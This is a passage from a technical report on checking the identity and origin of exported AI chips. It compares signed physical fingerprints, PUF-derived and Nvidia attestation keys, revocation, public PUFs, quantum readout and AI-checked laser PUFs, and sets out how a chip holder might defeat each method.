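The issuer digitally signs a record with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes a single bit of the record, the check fails. GS1 (2024), the organisation behind retail barcodes, has a guideline for signing product data this way. But a signature alone doesn't stop copying, because a counterfeiter can copy the label and its signature together. Keshav (1994), in *Making certificates hard to forge*, solved this by attaching a banknote to the certificate and signing the note's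 serial number, so a forger would have to forge the banknote too. A random physical marker can replace the banknote.

### Signing and checking

Kirovski (2010), in *Anti-Counterfeiting*, calls such a signed object a certificate of authenticity. To issue one, the manufacturer scans the marker and compresses the reading into a string of bits, f. It appends the data it wants to tie to the object, t, such as the model and serial number. It then hashes the combined string and signs the hash:

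w = f ‖ t

s = Sign(issuer's private key, H(w))

Here ‖ joins two strings and H is the hash function. The issuer stores w and s on the object, in a barcode or a cheap radio tag.

At a check, the inspector's device reads w and s, then scans the marker again to get a new reading, f′. It accepts the object and displays t if both of these conditions hold:

Verify(issuer's public key, H(w), s) = valid

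‖f − f′‖ < δ

The signature must match exactly, but it covers the stored reading, which never changes. Noise affects only the second condition, where the threshold δ allows for it, so this method needs no helper data.

The issuer chooses δ to limit both false rejections and false acceptances, and Kirovski wants false acceptances to be much rarer. This suits an inspection because an inspector can rescan a rejected chip but has no reason to rescan an accepted one.

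The inspector's device also needs the right public key. Kirovski proposes that the device store only the key of a certifying authority. The authority signs the issuer's public key, and the issuer puts the resulting certificate on the tag.

In *Security based on Physical Unclonability and Disorder*, Rührmair, Devadas and Koushanfar point out that neither the tag nor the reader contains a secret. A thief who takes either apart learns nothing that would break the system. The only secret is the issuer's private key, which the issuer can guard in one place.

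### Fibres in paper and wires in rubber

Chen, Mihcak and Kirovski developed an early system of this kind at Microsoft Research in 2005, using paper labels with optical fibres scattered in them. If light enters one end of a fibre, the other end glows. A scanner lights part of the label and records the positions of the glowing ends. The issuer signs this record and prints the signed record on the label.

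Mihcak's *Overview of Recent Content Authentication Research at MSR Crypto, Redmond* reports an average correlation of 89 per cent between readings of the same label and 12 per cent between readings of different labels, both with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the correlations are normally distributed, a cutoff at 50 per cent gives a false-acceptance rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and a false-rejection rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody could scan enough labels to confirm that the normal distribution holds so far from the average, but the gap between the two groups is wide. Mihcak estimated the cost of a scanner at $50 to $250.

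The signed record lists the fibres' positions, so a forger can use it as a plan. Kirovski warns that a machine able to place fibres precisely could copy a label one fibre at a time, although no such machine existed.

DeJean and Kirovski, in *RF-DNA* (2007), tried to make the published reading less useful to a forger. Their tag consists of randomly bent copper wires in silicone rubber and measures 25 by 50 by 3 millimetres. The materials cost about 5 cents at retail prices. The reader holds a grid of 50 small antennas half a millimetre from the tag. It sends radio waves at 5 to 6 gigahertz from one antenna, measures what arrives at another, and repeats this for different pairs.

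Each measurement depends on many wires, so moving one wire changes many measurements. A forger would have to work out a whole arrangement of wires that produces the signed values, and then build it. Kirovski considers the calculation exceptionally hard, but nobody has proved this.

DeJean and Kirovski tested eight tags, using 22 of the 1,225 possible pairs of antennas. When they removed one tag and put it back by hand, to within about a millimetre, the readings typically varied by less than half a decibel. They estimated that a full reading contains more than 50,000 bits of randomness, assuming that the antenna pairs are independent. They acknowledge that the pairs are not independent, and the tag's security relies on this dependence, so the real figure is lower.

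Lakafosis, Traille and colleagues later built a cheaper stand-alone reader with 25 antennas. A GPU would still be a difficult place for such a tag. Metal lids and heat sinks scatter radio waves, and Kirovski notes that nearby objects that do this can disturb the fingerprint.

### The inspector must use their own reader

Since the signed description is public, the holder knows the expected reading before the inspection starts. The check is therefore meaningful only if the inspector examines the object with their own reader. If the holder submits the reading instead, they can send a copy of the signed values with a little noise added.

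Random markers were first proposed for inspections of this kind. Rührmair and colleagues describe a Cold War plan to spray nuclear missiles with a thin layer of light-scattering particles. An inspector would light the layer from several angles, photograph the reflections, and compare the photographs with new ones taken on later visits. The host country could know every angle and every image, and study the layer for years, and still be unable to copy it. But the plan required inspectors to bring trusted equipment and use it on the missile itself.

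An AI chip's own electrical structure is convenient to read, but it is less suitable for checking against a published description, because the reading reaches the inspector through circuits and software the holder controls. If the issuer publishes a signed SRAM start-up pattern, the holder can store that pattern in a decoy, which will return it when inspected. Kirovski makes this objection to all chip fingerprints that a verifier checks against a fixed record, and the timing map of a GPU's cache has the same weakness.

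A signed description therefore works best with a marker that light or radio waves can reach from outside, such as a photographed surface or a tag with particles in the glue. Kirovski also recommends features large enough to see, so that the inspector can check that nothing sits between the marker and the reader. The drawback is that someone has to visit the data centre and physically access the hardware.

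The readers contain no secrets, so rival states can each build their own, and neither has to trust a machine that the other supplied.

### A certified key for remote checks

To check a chip from another country, the verifier needs something the chip can prove without revealing it. The issuer can certify a key that the chip derives from its PUF. At the factory, the chip reads its PUF, corrects the errors, and computes a private key and a matching public key. It releases only the public key, pk, and the issuer signs this together with the object's data:

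c = Sign(issuer's private key, H(pk ‖ t))

Later, the verifier sends a fresh random number, n. The chip recreates its private key and returns r = Sign(chip's private key, n). The verifier checks c with the issuer's public key, then checks r with pk. Everything the verifier stores can be public, because knowing pk doesn't let anyone sign as the chip. A decoy can still relay n to the genuine chip, so the certificate doesn't establish where the chip is.

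The chip could instead generate a random key once and store it. Bellemare's *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) prefers a PUF because an attacker with a microscope may be able to read a key stored in fuses, tiny links that the factory blows to record bits permanently. The factory could also generate the key outside the chip and write it in. *ZTEE*, an article from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, rejects this because whoever generates the key can keep a copy.

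A PUF stops the manufacturer from choosing the key, but the manufacturer may still be able to read it. The manufacturer could leave a hidden connection in the design, or someone could extract the key before the chip's protections are in place. Bellemare cites Sanctum, a research processor that uses a PUF to prove its identity. Sanctum's designers assumed that the manufacturer might try to read the key but would build the chip as designed. A state that suspects its rival's chipmaker would be unlikely to accept that the chip was built as designed.

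### Nvidia's device key and certificates

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already have a certified key for confidential computing, a feature that protects a customer's data from the company running the machine. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how this feature works on the H100. Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into fuses during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from a secret stored in its fuses and measurements of its firmware. It uses the attestation key to sign a report on its current state.

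Five certificates connect the report to Nvidia:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking the report; the device identity key signs it |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies the individual GPU as Nvidia's |
| Provisioner | Driver | Belongs to the authority that signs device identities |
| Model | Driver | Connects the provisioner certificate to the root |
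| Root | Verifier's own copy | Starting point of trust, signed by Nvidia itself |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier replaces it with a local copy. Otherwise, a holder could install a false driver with an entirely different certificate chain, and every signature in it would be valid.

The remote check looks almost the same as with a PUF. The main difference is that the identity key stays in fuses when the power is off. Gu and colleagues also explain that the security model for confidential computing excludes attackers who open the package and probe the chip. This exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer worried about the host's software, but it is a serious gap in an export inspection, where the chip's holder may be the attacker.

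Flashbots suggests frequent challenges as a defence. Some methods of extracting a key take several hours and probably ruin the chip. If the verifier requests a signature every few minutes or hours, a chip under attack will miss some of the requests. Network failures also cause missed requests, and this defence doesn't help against attacks that read the key while the chip keeps working.

Most of the certificate check needs no database, but in Nvidia's usual procedure the verifier still contacts Nvidia to check whether it has revoked any certificate and to download reference values for the firmware. Intel offers a service that can verify Nvidia GPUs locally but still gets both kinds of data from Nvidia. For sites without internet access, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local store of this data, Trust Outpost, which requires an agreement with Nvidia.

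### What the issuer can still falsify

A signed record can do the registry's first two jobs, supplying the expected response and confirming origin. It also reduces the registry keeper's power, because the issuer can't refuse to answer during a dispute and doesn't learn who checked which chip. The verifier still has to trust that what the issuer signed is true.

An issuer could put an older GPU's fingerprint in a record that names a newer model, and the signature would still be valid. With certified keys, it could create 500 key pairs on an ordinary computer, certify them all, and give them to an ally, who could then use software to pose as 500 chips. Physical fingerprints make this harder because the ally would need 500 real objects for the inspector's reader to scan.

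Anyone who steals the issuer's private key can do the same. An offline verifier cannot tell the thief's signatures from the issuer's, and the thief can put any date on a false record. Issuers limit the damage by using several levels of keys. For its network switches, Nvidia has a root key, a second key at headquarters, and further keys at each factory. If a factory's key leaks, Nvidia can revoke that key and keep the root, but all the genuine devices from that factory then need new certificates, and verifiers have to learn of the revocation.

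The obvious remedy is to have several independent parties each measure the marker and sign the result. This is easy with a physical marker because anyone with a reader can measure it. If a record needs signatures from two of three parties, one dishonest party can't create a false record or block a true one. But signers can only confirm what they observed. A laboratory in Geneva that receives a finished GPU can confirm its fingerprint and test its speed, but must rely on Nvidia for the rest of the description unless the laboratory's staff watched the chip being made.

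Other parties can sign the keys inside a chip only if the manufacturer allows it. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre hardware designs, has a specification that lets the owner of a certificate system issue device identities under its own root key. Nvidia doesn't support certificates from anyone else for the external security chips in its networking equipment. A similar rule for GPUs would prevent a second signer from joining without Nvidia's consent.

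### Opening chips to check the design

Another way to address distrust is to inspect the chips themselves. If the design were public, independent laboratories could compare finished chips with it and look for hidden circuits that leak the key. Flashbots proposes assigning chips to laboratories at random, so that a factory can't send the altered ones to a friendly inspector. Assigning approved chips to buyers at random would also keep the factory from targeting a particular customer.

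The most thorough method strips a chip layer by layer and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. It can find very small changes but destroys the chip, so a laboratory can never examine the chips that will be used. If a factory altered 1 per cent of its chips, a laboratory that opened 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the factory altered only 10 chips in a batch of 10,000, the chance would be about 26 per cent. Nothing in the photographs ties them to a particular chip, so a dishonest laboratory could also frame a manufacturer.

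Infrared light passes through silicon but not metal, so it can show roughly how densely a chip's transistors are packed without destroying the chip. Flashbots expects this method to detect large additions. A circuit that waits for one particular 64-bit value needs more than 400 transistors, which may be enough to detect. The method needs the back of the chip to be bare, so it conflicts with many of the coatings and seals that protect against tampering.

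No leading AI chip has a public design that a verifier could compare it with. Chip factories keep their process details secret, and the most advanced open process that Flashbots mentions is 130 nanometres, far behind the processes used for AI chips. A factory could show its designs to a few inspectors it chose, but the verifier would then have to trust that choice.

An inspector also can't tell from a photograph whether somebody has copied a key. Flashbots recommends combining a PUF with a random number generator on the chip and creating the final key only when an inspector or the buyer receives the chip, so that people who handled it earlier had no final key to copy. The inspector has to be present when the chip creates the key, or trust a report from someone who was.

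### Revocation and double use without a connection

A signature made in 2026 is still valid after someone steals the chip in 2027. Nvidia addresses this with an online service that reports whether a certificate is good, revoked or unknown. In an example in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the signed response is valid for 24 hours.

An inspector could download the answers in the morning and work offline all day. Alternatively, the holder could fetch a signed answer for each chip and present it with the chip, and the inspector would check the signature and date. Nvidia's *OCSP Client* includes a function that stores answers for as long as the verifier chooses, but a longer storage time gives a revoked chip longer to pass. In either case, Nvidia decides which chips are in good standing. It could revoke a foreign owner's certificates in a political dispute, which would make the owner's genuine chips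 fail the check.

Expiry dates are a cruder solution that needs no queries. If the issuer puts an expiry date in t and renews each certificate every 90 days, a stolen chip passes for at most 90 days after the theft, and for 45 on average. Renewal takes little work, because the issuer can sign the old reading again without seeing the chip. But an issuer who can refuse renewal regains much of the power that the offline scheme was meant to remove. If certificates last only a day, the issuer is in effect running a central registry that it updates daily.

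Double use is harder to prevent. If an operator moves certified chips to another site between inspections, every signature is valid both times, and two inspectors who don't share records can't detect the move.

Kirovski's partial remedy is to give each product two certificates, one showing that it is genuine and one showing that it is new. When the shop sells the product, it tears up the second certificate and returns the pieces to an inspector. An exported GPU could carry a similar tag that an official destroys at installation, which would stop a holder from declaring the GPU as a new delivery twice. The tag can't be used to count chips at repeated inspections, and someone still has to keep track of the torn tags. DeJean and Kirovski also suggest writing transactions onto the tag itself. A holder could erase them by restoring an earlier copy of the tag's memory, unless the memory allows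 only additions. To catch chips that move between sites, inspectors need to compare records, for example in a log that both sides hold.

### Signatures that outlast the chip

A certificate has to stay secure for as long as someone might rely on it. DeJean and Kirovski suggested RSA signatures, which an attacker can forge after factoring a large public number into two primes. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020 and rose twice that month. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition reached 862 bits and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896, both using AI coding agents that adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs. The article also reports Weis's view that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPU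 fleets. These organisations include the companies whose chips an inspector would be checking.

The work needed to factor a number N with the best known classical method grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes only about 30 times as much work as breaking an 896-bit key. A 2,048-bit key takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit key, which is still far from feasible. But better algorithms could reduce that margin, and a sufficiently large quantum computer would break RSA at any practical key length.

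Nvidia's example answer instead uses an elliptic-curve signature with a 384-bit key. The factoring method doesn't apply to it, but a large quantum computer would break it too. ML-DSA, a standard that the US government published in 2024, should resist quantum computers but has much longer signatures. The last column of the table uses the density of a colour barcode in Mihcak's slides, 1.2 kilobytes per square inch.

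| Signature | Work to break, compared with 896-bit RSA | Safe from known quantum attacks | Size | Space in barcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 1,024 bits | 30 times | No | 128 bytes | 0.7 cm² |
| RSA, 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | No | 256 bytes | 1.4 cm² |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 10¹⁷ times | No | 384 bytes | 2.1 cm² |
| Elliptic curve, 384 bits | Factoring doesn't apply | No | 96 bytes | 0.5 cm² |
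| ML-DSA-65 | Factoring doesn't apply | Yes | 3,309 bytes | 18 cm² |

Eighteen square centimetres is a lot of space on a GPU module, but 3,309 bytes fits easily in the chip's own memory or on an inspector's laptop. An issuer could sign new certificates with both ML-DSA and an elliptic-curve scheme and require both signatures to be valid, so that a forger would have to break two unrelated systems.

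An issuer can replace old certificates if it acts before the signature algorithm is broken. For a physical marker, the issuer signs the same fingerprint with a new key and sends out the new certificate. If the key is inside the chip, the chip must support the new algorithm and create a new key pair. It can sign the new public key with its old private key, so the issuer can tell that both keys belong to the same chip. Once attackers can forge the old signature, it no longer proves this, and someone has to visit every chip.

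## Checking a marker whose full description is public

A signed fingerprint doesn't work for remote checks, and a certified key works only as long as nobody has copied it. Researchers have looked for objects that can prove their identity from a distance even when everyone knows their exact structure. One idea uses objects that respond faster than any computer can simulate them. Another uses light pulses so weak that nobody can measure them fully.

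### Objects that answer faster than a simulation

In *SIMPL Systems*, Rührmair (2009) proposed a PUF whose responses anyone can calculate from a public description, but only slowly. SIMPL stands for "simulation possible, but laborious". Nathan Beckmann and Miodrag Potkonjak independently developed essentially the same idea at about the same time and called it a public PUF.

The issuer first measures the object and publishes a description of it, with a program that calculates responses from the description. The verifier sends a random challenge and starts a timer. The holder applies the challenge to the object and returns the response. If the response arrives after the deadline, the verifier rejects it. Otherwise, the verifier calculates the correct response from the description and compares the two. This calculation can be slow, because the deadline applies only to the holder. A forger's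 chance of passing shrinks exponentially as the verifier repeats the check with new challenges.

Rührmair's *SIMPL Systems as a Keyless Cryptographic and Security Primitive* gives a more exact definition. Let t_max be the longest time the object needs for a response, and let c be a number greater than one. An attacker may study the description for a set period and have the object itself for part of that time. The object meets the definition if the attacker then has almost no chance of answering a new random challenge correctly within c × t_max. The object therefore needs a vast number of possible challenges. At 10 nanoseconds per response, an attacker holding the object could record responses to about 3 × 10¹⁵ challenges in a year, roughly one in 6,000 of all 64-bit challenges.

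The definition also gives the attacker any extra information of a certain length, such as a key hidden in the object. This rules out an imitation that Rührmair describes, a chip that signs each challenge together with a random number and doesn't reveal the number. The chip answers immediately, but anyone who checks the signature has to try every possible random number. It behaves much like a SIMPL system from the outside, yet anyone who copies its key can copy the chip. A verifier therefore has to know how the object works as well as how fast it answers.

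### The time limit and how it erodes

An honest answer takes the object's own response time plus the network delay. A forger with a fast computer may be next door to the verifier and have almost no network delay. The verifier can tell them apart only if

t_device + t_network < t_simulation

Here t_network is the longest round trip the verifier has to allow for an honest holder, and t_simulation is the time the fastest simulator in the world would need. The deadline has to lie between the two sides.

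In Rührmair's example, the object answers in 10 nanoseconds and the best simulation takes 20. Any network would hide this difference. Rührmair's solution is a feedback loop, in which each response determines the next challenge and the holder returns only the last response. With k steps, the condition becomes

k × t_device + t_network < k × t_simulation

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the network delay is at most 50 milliseconds. The loop then needs more than 5 million steps. With 100 million steps, the object takes 1 second and the simulation takes 2, so the verifier can set a deadline of 1.05 seconds. The loop widens the gap in seconds but leaves the ratio at two, and faster simulators reduce the ratio:

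| Speed of the best simulator (illustrative) | Time for 100 million steps | Result with a 1.05-second deadline |
|---|---|---|
| As at enrolment | 2.00 s | 0.95 s late |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.33 s | 0.28 s late |
| 1.9 times as fast | 1.053 s | 0.003 s late |
| Twice as fast | 1.00 s | In time |

If the best simulator became 25 per cent faster each year, this margin would last just under three years, probably less than the working life of a GPU. An initial ratio of 1,000 would last about 31 years, but an honest verifier with an equally fast computer would then need 17 minutes to check each one-second answer, or 116 days to check one answer from each of 10,000 GPUs. The verifier could divide the work among many computers or, as Rührmair suggests, check only a random selection of the answers.

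An identity check can work with a small ratio because the forger only has to be unable to answer before the deadline. Exchanging secret keys, a use that Beckmann and Potkonjak proposed, needs a much larger ratio. The object's holder finds the key by searching through many challenges, and an eavesdropper can simulate this search in only c times as long, where c is the ratio. According to Rührmair, keeping the eavesdropper busy for 100 years would take the holder 8.76 hours at a ratio of 100,000, or 0.3 seconds at a ratio of 10 billion.

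A forger might also meet the deadline by using several processors in parallel. They can't work on different steps of the loop at once, because each step needs the result of the one before, but they can share the work within a step. In the example, two processors that split every step evenly would be fast enough. They would have to be very close together, because they would need to exchange results within a few nanoseconds, and a signal travels about a metre in that time. A forger who has had the description for years could design a special chip for this. In an export inspection, the suspected forger also runs a data centre full of processors built for parallel arithmetic.

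One wrong response also makes the loop's result wrong, because it changes every later challenge. For 99 out of 100 loops to end correctly, the object in the example can make only one error in 10 billion steps. Even the steady oxide-breakdown marker made far more errors than that. The object would therefore have to correct its errors at every step, and the time this takes counts towards t_device. Rührmair assumes stable responses and refers to other work for error correction.

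The allowance for network delay also makes a relay possible. In the example, the genuine object could be up to 5,000 kilometres away by fibre and still meet the deadline. As with the counter race, though, it couldn't respond to two inspectors at once.

### Hardware for public PUFs

One of the two kinds of circuit that Rührmair, Chen and colleagues proposed in *Towards Electrical, Integrated Implementations of SIMPL Systems* (2009) is a large array of altered SRAM cells that fail to store new data when the voltage is below a threshold. The voltage changes quickly during a challenge, so a simulator has to work out whether each write would have succeeded, which probably requires an extra reading step. Rührmair expects the small delay from this step to defeat forgers who use field-programmable gate arrays, but leaves open whether it would defeat someone who can pay for a custom chip.

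The other circuit is a cellular non-linear network, a grid of analogue cells that all influence each other at the same time. Rührmair cites literature in which such grids outperform digital computers by up to 1,000 times, though only in special tasks such as image recognition. This could give a much larger margin. Even the manufacturer might be unable to make two identical grids. Because the grids are complex analogue circuits, they may cost too much for cheap products, but the price would matter less on a GPU.

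An optical version shines an array of small lasers through a material that scatters light, and sensors on the other side measure the pattern. The challenge determines which lasers are on. With 10,000 lasers and 10,000 sensors, the pattern would form within nanoseconds, while a simulator would have to add up about 100 million stored values. Researchers built a proof of concept and showed that a program can learn to predict its responses, as a public description requires. The speed advantage is projected for a larger, faster version. It also looks smaller on today's hardware, because a processor that does 10¹⁴ additions a second would need only a microsecond if it could fetch the values quickly enough. The sums for different sensors are independent, so several processors could share them.

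Another group used field-programmable gate arrays and accepted an answer only if it arrived within the smallest possible number of clock cycles. Rührmair and colleagues, in a survey of unclonable objects that predates the first quantum demonstration in 2013, knew of no hardware that definitively solved the timing problem. Simulating the object must be too slow for a rich attacker but feasible for a verifier with an ordinary computer. The description must also be exact enough to predict the object's responses, yet tolerate changes in temperature and other conditions.

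A forger could also imitate the object with another piece of hardware instead of software. *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint* tested this with two programmable chips of the same design, each with 72 adjustable light paths. The researchers measured how manufacturing had shifted the light's phase in every path of both chips, then programmed the first chip to cancel the differences. This reduced the average share of bits that differed between the two chips' responses from 44.5 per cent to 29.1 per cent, which was still about ten times the difference between repeated readings of one chip. The remaining mismatch came mainly from differences in how the chips split, lost and detected light.

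This is encouraging, but the verifier would need a strict threshold. The corrected responses had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so if they follow a normal distribution, about a third would pass a verifier who allows a quarter of the bits to be wrong. The experiment also didn't time a computer simulation, and 72 light paths are few enough that a simulation might well respond as quickly as the marker.

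Chips that compute with light are the closest this research has come to AI hardware. *Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions* (2025) describes an AI accelerator that also produces 256-bit keys from its optical variations. The researchers used 125 settings and recorded each response 60 times. However, an authority checks the device by comparing its key with the expected one, so the design still needs the registry.

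A working public PUF would completely take over the registry's first job, because anyone could calculate the expected response to any challenge, with no stored list to run out. If the issuer also signed the description, the signature would do the second job, confirming origin. Simultaneous challenges would help somewhat with counting, but the public PUF can't record whether a chip has been stolen or revoked. The verifier would have to trust an estimate of the fastest simulator anyone could build, instead of the keeper of a secret list.

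GPUs already in use can't serve as public PUFs through their ordinary calculations, because another GPU of the same model does them just as fast. The race for a shared counter might work, but Tee and Happel have not tried to simulate it. The other designs need new circuits in the chip or its package, and designers would first have to prove that those circuits have a speed advantage.

### Challenges too faint to measure

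With an ordinary optical token, a forger who knows the token's structure can photograph the incoming light (the challenge), calculate the response, and project it back. Quantum readout prevents this by sending so little light that the forger can't determine the challenge. Boris Škorić described the method in theory, and Goorden, Horstmann and colleagues demonstrated it in *Quantum-Secure Authentication with a Classical Key* (2013).

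Their token, which they call a key, is a layer of zinc oxide particles that scatters light. During enrolment, they shone plenty of light on it in different patterns and recorded its response to each. Each pattern was a 50-by-50 grid, and a spatial light modulator shifted the light in each square by half a wavelength or not at all. The full record of a key takes up about 50 megabytes.

To check a key, the verifier sends a very weak, 500-nanosecond pulse of light in a randomly chosen pattern. The light scatters off the key and reaches a second modulator, which the verifier has set to undo the expected scattering. If the key is genuine, the light becomes a flat wave again, and a lens focuses about 60 per cent of it into one bright spot. A detector behind a pinhole at that spot counts the photons, the smallest units of light. A wrong key scatters the light differently, so almost none passes through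 the pinhole.

Each pulse contained about 230 photons, spread over about 1,100 modes, which are the independent components of the light's shape. A forger who measures n photons learns about roughly n modes, too few to reconstruct the whole pattern. If K is the number of modes, the security of a pulse depends on the ratio

S = K / n

which was about 5 in the experiment. The best forgery based on measuring the pulse produces at most about 1/(S + 1) as many counts as the genuine key. Goorden and colleagues cautiously used S = 4, which gives a fifth. They accepted the key if the detector counted at least three photons:

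| What answers the pulse | Average count | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine key | 4.3 | 91% |
| Best forgery that measures the pulse (calculated) | 0.86 | At most 6% |
| Wrong key (simulated with random challenges) | 0.016 | 0.00017% |

The 91 per cent was measured. Goorden and colleagues write that the counts resemble a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare random events, but a Poisson distribution with an average of 4.3 would give only about 80 per cent. Either way, one pulse isn't enough. Over ten pulses, the genuine key gives about 43 counts and the best forgery fewer than 9. Goorden and colleagues calculate that both error rates then fall to about 1 in 10,000, and to about 1 in a billion after 20 pulses.

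A forger could try to trigger the detector by flooding it with light. Goorden and colleagues suggest adding a second detector for light that falls outside the pinhole, and occasionally sending false challenges for which the correct response is no photons.

The forger could instead build an optical device that scatters light just as the key does, without measuring anything. For 1,100 modes, this would take around a million connected optical elements, each losing less than 0.01 decibels of light. In 2013, the best comparable networks had about ten, and the programmable chips from 2026 have 72. The device would also have to be tiny. With a suitable light source, waves interfere only if their path lengths differ by less than about 30 micrometres, so a bulky hologram or network would not produce the right pattern.

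Goorden and colleagues don't report a long-distance test. They used two halves of one modulator to send and receive the light, and the key was under a microscope lens. Over a long distance, the shape of the pulse would have to arrive intact, but standard long-distance fibre carries only one mode, and thicker fibre with many modes scrambles the pattern. Photons would also be lost. If four-fifths of them disappeared on the way, a genuine key would give about 0.86 counts per pulse, as many as the best forgery over a path without loss. The verifier would then have to compare the light in the spot with all the light that comes back, and use more pulses.

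In *Continuous-variable quantum authentication of physical unclonable keys*, Nikolopoulos and Diamanti (2017) propose directing the scattered light into a single mode and measuring its wave against a reference beam, instead of counting photons. They expect existing equipment to be good enough.

Quantum readout is therefore closer to an on-site inspection than to a check over the internet. It improves on the signed photograph of a surface because the inspector doesn't have to check that nothing sits between the reader and the marker. A holder can't relay the challenge over a data network, because that would require measuring it first. To relay it, the holder would have to send the light itself to the genuine key and back, for example through mirrors to the next room.

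Someone still has to do the registry's first job of supplying the expected responses, but this record can be public, so stealing it does no harm. Records for a million chips would take up about 50 terabytes. Alternatively, each chip's record could be kept with the chip and signed by the issuer, and the signature would also verify the chip's origin. Inspectors still have to compare lists to catch chips that move between visits, and the method doesn't show a chip's status.

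For a GPU, the scattering layer would have to be within reach of the inspector's microscope lens and join the die to its package so that nobody could move the layer to another chip. As with other optical markers, the cooler is in the way. The reading time would be manageable. At 100 milliseconds per pulse, 20 pulses take 2 seconds, or about five and a half hours for 10,000 chips, not counting the time to uncover and align each one. Goorden and colleagues expect faster modulators to cut the time for 20 pulses to less than a millisecond.

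### A trained model instead of stored responses

RAPTOR, the neural network for gold-particle markers, needs a stored reading to compare with the new one. A network from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia needs only the new reading. *Physical unclonable functions based on chaotic vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers for dynamic authentication* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the KAUST system, which uses lasers barely 200 micrometres wide that emit light from the surface of a chip. Their D shape makes the light inside them mix chaotically, so their brightness fluctuates in ways that are hard to predict.

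The challenge is a choice of laser, electric current and temperature, as Optics and Photonics News' *Laser-Based Digital Security System* explains. The response is a rapidly changing stream of light, which the system cuts into keys. These keys keep changing even if the challenge stays the same, so a verifier can't compare them with a stored copy. But all keys from the same laser at the same setting share statistical features, as different texts in one person's handwriting do. According to KAUST, the researchers trained an AI model to recognise these features. The model is used to check whether a new key fits the laser and setting the verifier asked for.

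Each laser produces more than 500 gigabits a second and uses less than a picojoule per bit. An earlier version of the work, *Chaos-based scalable optoelectronic physical unclonable functions with AI-driven dynamic authentication*, reported more than 300 gigabits a second. KAUST's *Chaotic VCSELs enable ultrafast photonic PUFs for dynamic authentication* reports that issuing a key takes at least about 10 nanoseconds and that each key has more than 5,000 bits of entropy. At 500 gigabits a second, a laser produces 5,000 bits in 10 nanoseconds, so nearly every bit would have to be random to reach that entropy.

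Entropy here measures how hard it is to guess the next key exactly, but a forger needs only a key with the right statistics, because the model accepts any such key. Zhou and colleagues report a false-positive rate near zero for the keys they tested, but a forger with a copy of the model can search for others that pass. If the model wrongly accepted one candidate in a billion, a computer that tried a million a second would find one in about 17 minutes, and a program that works backwards from the model's output might be much faster. Zhou and colleagues developed a second, generative network partly to resist such attacks, which they call model inversion. Publishing the model is therefore riskier than publishing the description of a SIMPL system, whose definition assumes that the attacker knows everything.

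The laser's owner may be able to fool the check even more simply, by recording a second of output at each setting, moving the laser elsewhere, and having a decoy play back a different recorded key at every check. One second at one setting contains about 100 million keys and takes up 62.5 gigabytes. The model would receive genuine keys with the right statistics, and even a verifier who remembered all earlier keys would find no repeats. Unless another part of the protocol ties each key to the moment of the check, the system protects a cooperative owner against outsiders but not a verifier against the owner. This may be acceptable for cloud services, which Zhou and colleagues designed the system for, but not for export inspections.

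KAUST presents the model as a way to avoid large databases of stored keys. The model still depends on enrolment, because the researchers had to measure the lasers at their different settings to train it. If an issuer adds new lasers, or old ones change with age, someone has to take new trusted measurements and send every verifier an updated model. Verifiers must also trust whoever trained the model. An inspector can check an entry in a table of responses by measuring the object again, but can't test a neural network on every possible input. A dishonest issuer could train it to accept one extra laser, or a pattern that only an ally knows.

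Several states could reduce this risk if each attended the enrolment, kept a copy of the measurements, and trained its own model. They would then be storing enrolment data again, at least during training. Rührmair and colleagues describe an older way to distribute secret models for ordinary PUFs. The issuer encrypts the model and stores it on the object, and a verifier with the decryption key can work offline. But every verifier must then protect a key, and anyone who steals one can read the models it decrypts.

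The trained model thus does only part of the registry's first job. It replaces the list of expected responses with a smaller file, which still comes from a trusted party and probably has to stay secret. A verifier can use it to link a laser to an issuer only as far as they trust the training data. The model doesn't count chips, and the issuer has to distribute a new model or keep a separate list to revoke one.

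So far, Zhou and colleagues have tested the lasers in the laboratory and designed a package that stacks them with their electronics and would use an estimated 2.04 picojoules per bit. Yating Wan, who led the work with Boon Ooi, told Optics and Photonics News that the next step is a complete packaged module, followed by tests in practical cloud and edge-computing systems. In a GPU package, the lasers would sit beside a very hot chip. Because their temperature is part of the challenge, the module would have to keep it steady as the GPU's workload changes, or a genuine chip might fail the check against the model.

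## Giving the verifier a matching physical object

A verifier needs neither a public description nor a list of responses if it has a second object with the same random structure as the marker. It applies each challenge to its own object and compares the result with the marker's response. Nobody can copy a finished PUF, so the two objects must get their shared structure during manufacture. Researchers have done this with silicon chips and DNA. In a related proposal, the parts of a single package check each other.

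### Two chips with one fingerprint

If someone tears a sheet of paper in half, the torn edge is random, but the halves fit together. Lee, Jung and colleagues at MIT (2026) applied this idea to silicon in *Self-Programmable Twin PUFs Via Photovoltaic Energy Harvesting During The Pre-Wafer-Dicing Stage*. The group includes members of the team that made the glue tag. Factories make many chips side by side on one wafer and then saw them apart. Before sawing, Lee and colleagues create the random structure along the border between two neighbouring chips.

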